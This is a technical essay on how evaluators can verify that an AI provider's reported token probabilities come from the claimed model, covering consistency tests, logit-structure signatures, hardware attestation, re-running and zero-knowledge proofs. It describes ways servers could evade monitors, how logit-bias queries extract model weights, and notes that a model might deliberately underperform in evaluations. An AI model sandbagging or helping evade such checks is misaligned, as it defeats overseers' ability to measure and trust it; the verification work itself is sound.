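A mismatch shows that the server doesn't sample from the probabilities it reports, but the cause can be innocent. For instance, the server may sample at temperature 0.5 but follow the convention of reporting probabilities at temperature 1. In the example, this gives a mean surprisal of 0.557 and an entropy of 0.832. The evaluator should therefore request a sampling temperature of 1 and turn off nucleus sampling, if the interface allows it.

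Some servers ignore such requests or hide their settings. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* that outsiders can tell from the text whether a server uses nucleus sampling or draws only from the k most likely tokens. For instance, if a token with a reported probability of 0.09 is missing from 50 samples, a cut-off is a likely explanation, since this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

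An ordinary sampling setting should affect all topics alike. The evaluator can look for a single temperature that reconciles the reported probabilities with the generated text, then check whether it works on every topic. If it works for cooking and history but not for chemistry, the server is handling some questions differently, which is much harder to explain as a default setting.

### Noise between identical queries

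Comparing one query with another is less exact, because even an honest server's logprobs vary a little. Chauvin and colleagues explain that most inference software gives the same result when it processes the same batch of requests again, but batch size changes with demand. When it changes, the server adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them at different points.

The effect can be visible in a single logprob. With the bfloat16 steps of 0.125 described earlier, a logit close to 20.06 might round to 20 on one run and 20.125 on the next. Different graphics processors and software versions add further variation.

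Averaging reduces random noise. Suppose a logprob varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the server raises its reporting temperature from 1 to 1.05. In the running example, this raises C's logprob by 0.07, and the evaluator would need about 40 readings before the change and 40 after to notice it. Averaging doesn't remove a lasting difference between two kinds of hardware, so an evaluator who finds a small, steady shift can't tell from its size whether the rival replaced a machine or changed the model.

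The entropy test largely avoids this problem. Each token comes with the probabilities from the model run that produced it, so the evaluator never has to compare runs.

### Watching for changes

Chauvin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use a permutation test to separate real changes from noise. The evaluator sends the same short prompt several times to each of two endpoints, or to one endpoint at two different times, requesting one token with its top-k report each time. The evaluator then averages each listed token's logprob within each group. The test statistic S is the absolute difference between the two groups' averages, averaged across tokens.

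To test whether S is larger than noise would produce, the evaluator pools the readings, repeatedly divides them at random into two new groups, and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one. With three readings in each group, there are only 20 divisions and the p-value can't fall below 0.10, but with ten in each group there are 184,756 divisions.

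They tried this with ten readings per group on the 290 altered copies of small models described earlier. The alterations included further training, random noise in the weights, and deleting a fraction of the weights:

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

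The 95% intervals for the two best methods overlap, so the logprob method's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. At the prices used for the table, a minimum output of 16 tokens would raise that cost to about $1.70 a year. The logprob method could often detect a single step of further training, or the removal of a thousandth of the weights. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of training that makes much smaller changes to a model.

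Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 commercial endpoints, but no one has independently confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details about theirs, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. None of the 37 involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints or the single DeepSeek endpoint, but the researchers had watched the DeepSeek endpoint for only about a month.

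The real number of changes may well be higher, because they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. S had to exceed 1.0, so the listed tokens' probabilities had to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A switch to reporting at temperature 2 gives an S of only 0.41 in the three-token example, but it would give a larger S in a real top-20 report, where many of the tokens are much less likely.

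For a foreign evaluator, the most useful comparison may be between its official account and ordinary accounts bought under other names. A rival that falsifies probabilities only for official evaluators will return different numbers to the ordinary accounts. The evaluator can send the same prompts from both kinds of account and run the permutation test. It should use several ordinary accounts to measure how much they differ from each other.

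Chauvin and colleagues name several ways a provider could evade their method. It could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer only those consistently, or store old logprobs and return them. Storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory, but storing them for very short prompts would force the monitor to use longer, more expensive ones. The provider could also refuse requests for very short outputs, or make a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as making replies end sooner.

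They expect the risk to a provider's reputation to discourage such evasion, but a government with a military secret may care less about its reputation than a company does. The better protection is that almost any prompt works. Across the 16 prompts they tested, the AUROC was only about 0.01 higher with the longest than with the shortest, so an evaluator can use prompts that look like normal traffic and spread them over many accounts.

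### The structure of the logits

A language model calculates its logits from a list of d numbers, where d is its internal width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix that has one row for each token. A model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens therefore calculates 128,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so it can't produce most combinations of logits.

In a toy model with a width of 1, the matrix might contain 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C. Depending on the prompt, the logits could be 2, 1 and 0 or 4, 2 and 0, but never 2, 0 and 1. In a real model, the possible logit vectors fill a d-dimensional subspace of a much larger space.

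#### Finding the width

An evaluator can measure this space from the probabilities. It collects the complete logprobs for more than d different prompts and subtracts each vector's average from its entries, which removes the constant that separates logprobs from logits. It then calculates the singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. The values after the first d reflect only rounding error. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes the position of the steepest drop in these values as the width.

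In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this structure to recover the entire final matrix of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to symmetries, for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published a similar method the same year. They later reported, in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), that OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-3.5 Turbo a width of at most about 4,650.

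These attacks needed more logprobs than a top-k report contains, and the researchers obtained them through logit bias. If a customer subtracts 1 from a token's logit, every other token becomes slightly more likely. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives the hidden token's probability in terms of the top token's logprob before the change (y) and after it (y′):

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

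In the running example, subtracting 1 from C's logit raises A's logprob from −0.4076 to −0.3490. From this change, the formula gives C a probability of 0.090, even though C never appears in a report.

The formula can also detect tempering. If the server applies the bias first and then calculates its report at temperature 2, the bias has only half its proper effect on the logit. The formula then gives 0.116 for C, while the server's own report gives 0.186. The test would miss the tempering if the server applied the bias afterwards.

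Customers can rarely do this now. Cai and colleagues note that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias after the attacks became public, and that no well-known provider returns complete logprobs. Even if an interface lets an evaluator choose 20 tokens per query, finding a width of 4,096 requires values for more than 4,096 tokens on each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 840,000 queries. In practice, the evaluator needs full logits, which a rival would have to agree to provide.

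#### What the width suggests

A model's width gives a rough idea of its size. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × d² parameters, where d is the width. The width doesn't reveal the number of layers, so a model with a width of 4,096 could have about 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers or 12.9 billion with 64. A model with a width of 8,192 and 80 layers has about 64 billion. The formula fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and can have many times more parameters than it gives.

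Width is most useful as a test of honesty when the evaluator already knows what to expect. If the rival has said that its best model has a width of 8,192 and the logits span 4,096 dimensions, the server is running a different model. The test can't distinguish the new model from an older one of the same width.

The space can also help show whether a model has changed, because further training usually shifts it a little. Cai and colleagues suggest monitoring it to detect fine-tuning, model substitution and hidden system prompts. But a system prompt doesn't alter the final matrix, so a more likely sign of one is that the logprobs change while the space stays the same.

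This structure makes it hard for a server to keep inventing values, because if it makes up each token's probability separately, the vectors will spread over far more than d dimensions. Tempering preserves the structure, since dividing every logit by 2 leaves the vector in the same space. In the toy model, this turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which the model could have produced for some other prompt.

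#### Whether the structure works as a signature

Someone who has collected enough outputs to find the space can produce new vectors that lie in it, so lying in the right space doesn't prove where a vector came from. Finlayson and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that a genuine logit vector must also lie on the surface of a particular ellipse in d dimensions. Almost all current models rescale their internal list of numbers to a fixed length before the last multiplication, which puts every list on the surface of a sphere. The final matrix then stretches and rotates that sphere into the ellipse.

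To check a vector, a verifier reverses the final multiplication and sees whether the result has the right length. In a test on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, each model's outputs were first moved into the other models' spaces. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

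Forging the ellipse from the outside is expensive, because it takes about d²/2 outputs to determine its shape:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost at September 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

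The forger then has to fit an ellipse to the data, which takes time proportional to d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting for up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They offer this estimate only as a guide, and they can't rule out a shortcut that avoids the fitting.

This difficulty doesn't protect a foreign evaluator, since the likely forger is the rival, who has the weights. A rival can choose any point on its own sphere, multiply it by its own matrix, and get logprobs that carry a valid signature even though the model never computed them for that prompt. It would have to search for a point that gives the false values it wants, but it can search in thousands of dimensions. The rival could also join genuine outputs saved from different prompts. Finlayson and colleagues discuss this method and suggest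 catching it by keeping a record of all outputs or by checking whether each vector fits the text before it.

The evaluator also needs the ellipse to verify anything, but the effort required to work it out stops evaluators as well as forgers. The rival would have to hand it over, and the evaluator would have to trust that it belongs to the real model. With a trustworthy copy, the evaluator could detect careless editing, because tempering and other changes to the output usually move a vector off the ellipse. To avoid detection, the rival would have to construct false values that lie on it.

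#### What 20 logprobs reveal about the number format

A more modest structural check works with an ordinary top-20 report. Computers store numbers in formats that differ in precision. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues look for the constant that separates the logprobs from the logits (2.408 in the running example). Shifting every logprob by the right constant gives numbers that the server's format can represent.

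With 20 values, an accidental match is practically impossible. Suppose the format has steps of 0.125 and the evaluator requires each value to be within 0.001 of a step. A random value passes 1.6% of the time. One of the 20 values is used to set the shift, and the chance that the other 19 all pass is about 10⁻³⁴.

Zhang and colleagues found, using one API call per reading, that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. Their write-up, *precision extraction*, notes that interfaces usually return logprobs as 32-bit numbers, so an evaluator can't read the internal format directly from the reply. The result also supports the innocent explanation for the 0.125 gaps that an OpenAI customer took for tampering.

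The format shows how a server stores its logits, but not how capable the model is or how heavily the provider has compressed the weights. It is more useful for comparing what different users receive. If ordinary customers receive bfloat16 values and an official evaluator receives values that fit only a 32-bit format, either the two are getting answers from different systems or someone is processing the evaluator's numbers afterwards. This comparison would detect bfloat16 logits that had been divided by 1.05, but not by 2, because half of a bfloat16 number is normally another bfloat16 number.

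### Tests that need a copy of the model

An evaluator with the weights can run the model and compare its logprobs with the server's. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that relies on software alone, but still not accurate enough. When they ran identical models on two kinds of graphics processor and with different inference programs, the logprobs differed even among the first 20 tokens. Comparing the text word for word does not work either. Over 100 prompts, no commercial service they tried exactly reproduced the output they had generated themselves with Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, even when the model always chose the most likely token.

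Tests based on text alone did badly at detecting compressed models, which store each weight in fewer bits. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from a compressed version's were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of replies did better with large models, but could no longer reliably detect the compressed version when the server used it for only a fifth of the requests.

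In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a local copy more efficiently. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, they request one reply from the service and generate 100 with their own copy. They score every reply by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens tend to be. If the service's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard test checks whether they do.

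The test's score is its power, the chance that it raises an alarm when the server is cheating, averaged over every possible share of substituted replies. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| What the server substitutes | Average power |
|---|---|
| Model compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

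When tried on commercial services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B from two providers almost every time. An older method also flagged one provider in every trial because that provider's replies lacked a leading space, a mistake the new test avoided. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works and could use the real model to answer the prompts most likely to expose the provider.

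*API-TAIL*, a company's preprint from October 2026, is designed for servers that substitute only a small share of replies and use unknown settings. It uses the auditor's copy to calculate z for every reply, then chooses the temperature at which the scores average zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which tend to affect all replies in the same way. Replies with a z above 3 are still suspicious, and the auditor compares their number with a threshold based on local replies generated under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

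Honest services rarely triggered the test. For the 26 endpoints that it treats as plain, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The table shows its power when 10% of 200 replies claiming to be from Qwen3.8-27B came from another model:

| Actual source of the substituted replies | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, independent provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
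| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. On the short replies, the test by Zhu and colleagues had zero power to detect the same main substitute after *API-TAIL* calibrated it for the same range of honest settings. That comparison used an adapted version of a competing method, so it needs independent repetition.

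The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which a state might choose if it wanted to make its newest model look weaker. None of the trials replaced more than 25% of the replies. Replacing all of them could be easier to detect because more replies would differ, but choosing the temperature to fit the whole batch might hide part of the difference.

#### Why these tests rarely help with a closed foreign model

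These tests require a trusted copy of the claimed model, which the evaluator of a closed foreign model doesn't have. When the weights are public, the evaluator can study the model directly and needs these tests only to check a particular service.

An evaluator can check whether a service runs one of the rival's older open-weight models instead of its secret flagship, even though it can't confirm that the service runs the flagship. If the replies are indistinguishable from an older model's, the rival needs to explain why. This test works only when the substitute's weights are public.

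In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee studied the similar question of whether a service runs a model derived from a known one. They computed a score from normal replies and the logprob of each returned token, without controlling the prompts. Over 182 variants from six model families, the score separated descendants of a given model from other members of the same family with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00, but the signal disappeared without logprobs.

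The score can't show which descendant a service is running, and a provider can defeat it with a suitable system prompt. Kim and Lee therefore recommend using it to choose which services to investigate further, not as proof. A government could use it when it suspects a foreign company of building on a domestic model, because the evaluator would have access to the suspected parent. The provenance test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which works even with sampled text, could also be used in this case if the domestic developer kept a record of its training order. Neither method would show how capable the foreign model is.

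### When the numbers are true but the model is wrong

Without a copy of the model, the evaluator depends mainly on comparing the probabilities with the text and comparing one account with another. The two methods catch different kinds of deception:

| What the server does | Probabilities against text | Evaluator's account against ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tempers everyone's reports | Detects | Misses |
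| Tempers only the evaluator's reports | Detects | Detects |
| Hides a common token from everyone | Detects | Misses |
| Hides a very rare token from everyone | Misses without millions of samples | Misses |
| Gives only the evaluator a weaker model | Misses | Detects |
| Gives everyone a weaker model | Misses | Misses |

The last row describes the most complete form of consistent substitution. Suppose the rival serves model X from the earlier example in place of model Y. The server reports 0.7 for each correct token, and sampling produces that token 70% of the time. Mean surprisal equals mean entropy. The logits span a space of X's width, lie on X's ellipse and fit X's number format, and next month's readings match this month's. Because all of these outputs come from X, more queries only measure X more precisely.

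Checks of internal consistency can't solve this problem, because they compare the server's outputs with each other, and these all come from a real language model working normally. A server that samples from altered probabilities can pass the frequency tests for the same reason. If it removes "penguin" from the list and never writes the word, the report accurately describes the service but not the model behind it.

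Probabilities that pass these tests probably describe whatever system answered the evaluator, so the evaluator can use them for scores, forecasts and rare-event estimates of that system. Unless the rival recognised the questions and had answers ready, the results also set a lower bound on what it can do, because it must have a model at least as capable as the one it served. They don't show whether the rival has other models.

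To learn whether X is the rival's real model, the evaluator needs evidence other than the server's answers, such as the weights or attestation by the hardware that ran them.

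## Tying the probabilities to the real model

To show that a reported probability comes from a particular model, a developer has to identify the model and then give evidence that it produced the number. Identifying the model takes almost no effort, but providing the evidence is harder because the available methods are slow, require the weights, or rely on hardware that one side may not trust.

### Committing to the weights

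A developer can identify a model without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the developer reads a file of about 140 gigabytes once and publishes a 32-byte hash.

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal part of the file later. The developer divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. If there are a million blocks, the developer can prove that a given block belongs to the committed file by showing the block and 20 hashes.

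A plain hash shows only whether two models are identical, but developers often modify a model between testing and release. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart suggest recording each change in a cryptographic audit trail, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few modifications.

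The commitment leaves the main attack open, because a server can publish one model's hash and run another model.

### Attested execution

With attestation, the chip provides evidence of what it ran. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the program and the weights it loads. The evaluator sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, which prevents the server from reusing an old signature. The evaluator then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with the published commitment.

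The developer has to publish the hashes and let the evaluator read the program, because attestation only shows which code ran. A program that divides the logits by 2 before reporting them would receive an equally valid signature. The attested program also has to produce and sign the final reply so that the rival can't alter the logprobs after they leave the protected part of the chip.

The overhead is small. In 2025, Cai and colleagues found that throughput for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA's version worked only on a single graphics processor, which is not enough for a frontier model, though this limit may no longer apply.

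Someone who extracts the private key can sign any hash and make a weaker model look like the committed one. According to Scher and Thiergart, NVIDIA did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. A rival that owns the data centre can take the chips there apart.

### Re-running a random sample

An evaluator could instead check the reported logprobs on a machine that both sides trust. The server logs every reply and commits to the log. The evaluator picks replies at random, and the trusted machine runs the committed weights on the same text and compares its logprobs with the reported ones. If the server in the running example reported logprobs at temperature 2, the difference would be clear after a few tokens, whereas the test from outside needed about 85.

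If the rival falsifies 1% of its replies, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one falsified reply. If it falsifies 0.1%, the chance is 26%. The evaluator can raise the chance by choosing the replies that matter most, provided the rival has already committed to its answers.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check the sampling as well. Much current software picks a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.4 and −0.5. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.5, so the server must write B. Anyone who knows the seed that generated the random numbers can repeat the calculation, and a reply of A would be suspicious even though A is the most likely token.

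In experiments on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier used the same seed. The verifier could almost always detect a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens. Re-running takes less computing time than the original work because a graphics processor can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

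Small differences between machines still limit the precision of the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs to 1,000 identical requests, even though it always chose the most likely token. Special software can remove much of this variation if both sides use the same kind of hardware. The verifier could then demand identical logits, so even a reporting temperature of 1.05 would be obvious.

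The main obstacle is that the weights have to be on the trusted machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a data centre that could make this acceptable. The evaluator would supply and operate the chips, while the developer would control the surrounding room, search people as they leave, and limit how much information gets out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The method also covers only logged replies, so it can't detect a second service that the rival keeps out of the log.

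### Fingerprints of the calculation

A server can also save compact evidence of its internal calculation as it runs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Every 32 tokens, it records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the full lists for all 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

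The validator runs the committed model on the same text and compares the two sets of numbers. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the differences between the mantissas are small. Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model changed nearly all 128.

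TOPLOC took 0.26 milliseconds per token to create the fingerprint and 81 milliseconds to check it. It is less reliable at detecting slight retraining or 8-bit arithmetic.

The developer has to show the validator the weights, so a foreign evaluator of a closed model again needs a machine that both sides trust. *VeriLLM* (2025) criticises TOPLOC for this reliance on a trusted third party. Once the validator has run the model, it has the correct logprobs and can compare them with the reported ones. The fingerprint adds evidence that the server ran the same model at the time.

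The fingerprint doesn't show which model wrote the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a server could write a reply with a small model, run that reply through the large one, and submit the large model's fingerprint. A rival that wants its strong model Y to look like the weaker X could do this easily, since it has both. But if it reports Y's probabilities for text that X wrote, comparing surprisal with entropy may expose the mismatch. This attack doesn't arise in text scoring, because the evaluator supplies the text.

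### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the evaluator check the calculation without seeing the weights or trusting anyone's chips. It resembles a shortcut for checking a matrix product C = AB, in which one chooses a random list of numbers v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and if C contains an error, the results will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof applies checks of this kind to committed values, so the evaluator never sees A or B. The evaluator needs only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof, although the developer normally has to disclose the model's architecture too.

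The best-known system for language models is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one run of the model. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time to verify a proof, which is probably a mistake. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 2.36 seconds for verifying a proof for the 7-billion-parameter version.

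Two papers from autumn 2026 give newer timings for other systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) times proofs for GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proving how a developer trained a model, but it also times the proof of a single run.

| Source of the timing | What the system proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, citing zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds |
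| Anchuri and colleagues, testing zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large on 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The systems differ in hardware and in the operations they cover, so the table doesn't rank them. All the models are far smaller than a frontier model.

Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would need weeks for a reply of 2,000 tokens, because they assume a separate proof for each token. An evaluator who reads probabilities should need much less time, because one run over a finished text gives the probabilities at every position, so a single proof could in principle cover a whole text-scoring query. At 388 seconds per proof, 500 questions would take about 54 hours. If the rival commits to all 500 answers first and then proves 30 chosen at random, the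 proofs take just over three hours, and the evaluator has a 96% chance of catching a rival that falsified a tenth of the 500.

*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model, so that many machines can work on them at once. The evaluator checks that the layers fit together and that the weight commitment matches the announced model.

These proofs cover a model that differs from the deployed one. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model, which Ong and colleagues say reduces its quality. The two sides would have to agree on how far the proven logprobs may differ from those of the ordinary service. The developer also sees the evaluator's questions, because it has to run the model on them.

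Anchuri and colleagues offer a faster compromise. The server commits to every intermediate value in a run. The evaluator then picks a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates each value along it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some weights and internal values. The check detects a model that behaves very differently from the committed one, and it withstood the forgeries the researchers tried, but this is a weaker guarantee than a proof of every step.

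### Whether rivals would trust the hardware

To rely on attestation, an evaluator has to trust both the company that designed the chip and the site that houses it. An American evaluator of a Chinese model might trust the design of an NVIDIA chip but not the site, because the Chinese side could physically attack the chip. If the model runs on Huawei chips, the evaluator has reason to distrust both the designer and the site. A Chinese evaluator has the same reason to distrust both when an American model runs on NVIDIA chips.

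Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this purpose. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security features in 2024, and a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An evaluation needs far fewer chips, but replacing only those would mean testing the model on different machines from those that serve customers.

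Separate monitoring devices, which are still at the proposal stage, would be an alternative to relying on security features inside the chips. The devices could record data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Both states would inspect the devices' design, oversee their production and take apart a random sample.

Attestation may be good enough between allies. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing, the industry's name for this kind of protected execution, in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A zero-knowledge proof may suit rivals better because it is the only one of these methods that requires neither trusted hardware nor access to the weights, but it is also the slowest.

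### What the proposals say about testing a rival's model

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for evaluations under an international agreement. The evaluator has to test the right model, both sides have to keep their secrets, and the tests have to measure what they are supposed to measure. They consider the first two to be narrow technical problems, and estimated in 2024 that proving the same model was used in training, evaluation and deployment was one to four years away. They are less hopeful about the third, because a model might deliberately underperform and attestation would still certify its low score. They think it may be impossible to rule out deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems.

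They also list methods that need little new technology. Inspectors could watch the developer run the tests, or the evaluator could repeat them through the public interface and compare the results. The developer has to take part, but with secure hardware the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on its honesty. They write that current external evaluations rely almost entirely on the developer's good faith.

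Baker and colleagues place such tests within a larger scheme of six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor data traffic, and sensors that measure power and other physical signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide evidence on its own, so the scheme can still work if one fails.

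They warn that testing public products has limits, because a state could use a model for disinformation, cyberattacks or unsafe research without offering it to the public. The state might also recognise and cheat a test of the public service, although they note that recognising a test may be difficult.

### What an agreed interface would specify

Even authentic probabilities are of little use if the evaluator doesn't know what they mean. An agreement would have to settle at least these points:

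| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Values | Logprobs at temperature 1, before truncation, penalties or logit bias, with the actual sampling settings listed separately |
| Tokens reported | At least the top 20 for every query, plus the total probability of the rest, with no rescaling or placeholder values |
| Text scoring | The logprob of every token in text the evaluator supplies, including an answer that follows the model's own reasoning |
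| Precision | Unrounded 32-bit values, the number format of the logits, and a limit on differences between identical queries |
| Model version | A hash of the weights, tokeniser, system prompt and software in every signed reply, with no change until the evaluation ends |
| Endpoint | The same service for tests and ordinary use, with the evaluator free to use unannounced accounts |
| Records | The sampling seed and a committed log of replies, so that a trusted machine can re-run them |

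Some of these requirements conflict with the developer's interests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that logits can reveal a model's architecture, but that evaluators need next-token probabilities for precise scores. A limit on queries could satisfy both the developer and the evaluators. For example, 50,000 queries would be far too few to measure a large model's width but enough for many tests.

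The developer might also object that a hash of the software discloses too much about its methods. For the version number alone, Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. This is enough if the evaluator trusts the developer, but a rival developer could attach the same identifier to two different models. The hash prevents this only if something such as attestation ties it to the running server.

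The evaluator also has secrets, such as its test questions, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect them. Protected hardware could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, if both trusted the hardware.

Using the same endpoint as customers creates another difficulty, because evaluators often want a version customers don't receive, one without safety training, to see the most a model can do. The developer would have to commit to both versions and use an audit trail to show how one was made from the other. Otherwise, a rival developer could present a weaker, unrelated model as the version without safeguards.

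### Whether the committed model is the strongest

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the rival has a model X and a stronger model Y. It publishes a hash of X's weights, runs X on attested hardware and reports X's true probabilities. Re-running a sample would confirm them, as would a zero-knowledge proof. None of this reveals Y, because each method checks only whether the probabilities came from the committed weights.

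Baker and colleagues treat verifying a declared use of AI chips and finding a stronger undeclared model as separate problems. Verifying a declared use means checking that it happened as described and that the model has the required properties. Finding a stronger undeclared model means showing that the rival has no unexplained computing time in its known data centres and no hidden data centres. They make this distinction explicit when they discuss a possible rule that states must share their best models. An inspector would need proof that the declared model produced the outputs and that it outperforms the developer's other models.

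The scheme focuses on thousands of chips running for months, which would cover the training of a frontier model. A small group using the finished model could go undetected, and its work might still be dangerous. Only the security features inside chips and the devices that monitor data traffic might detect use on that scale, and neither is ready.

For now, evidence about Y would have to come mainly from people and from Y's effects. Staff might report Y, or intelligence agencies might notice automation that X could not have achieved. But Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses of a powerful model, developing better AI and conducting cyber operations, may be hard to detect from outside.
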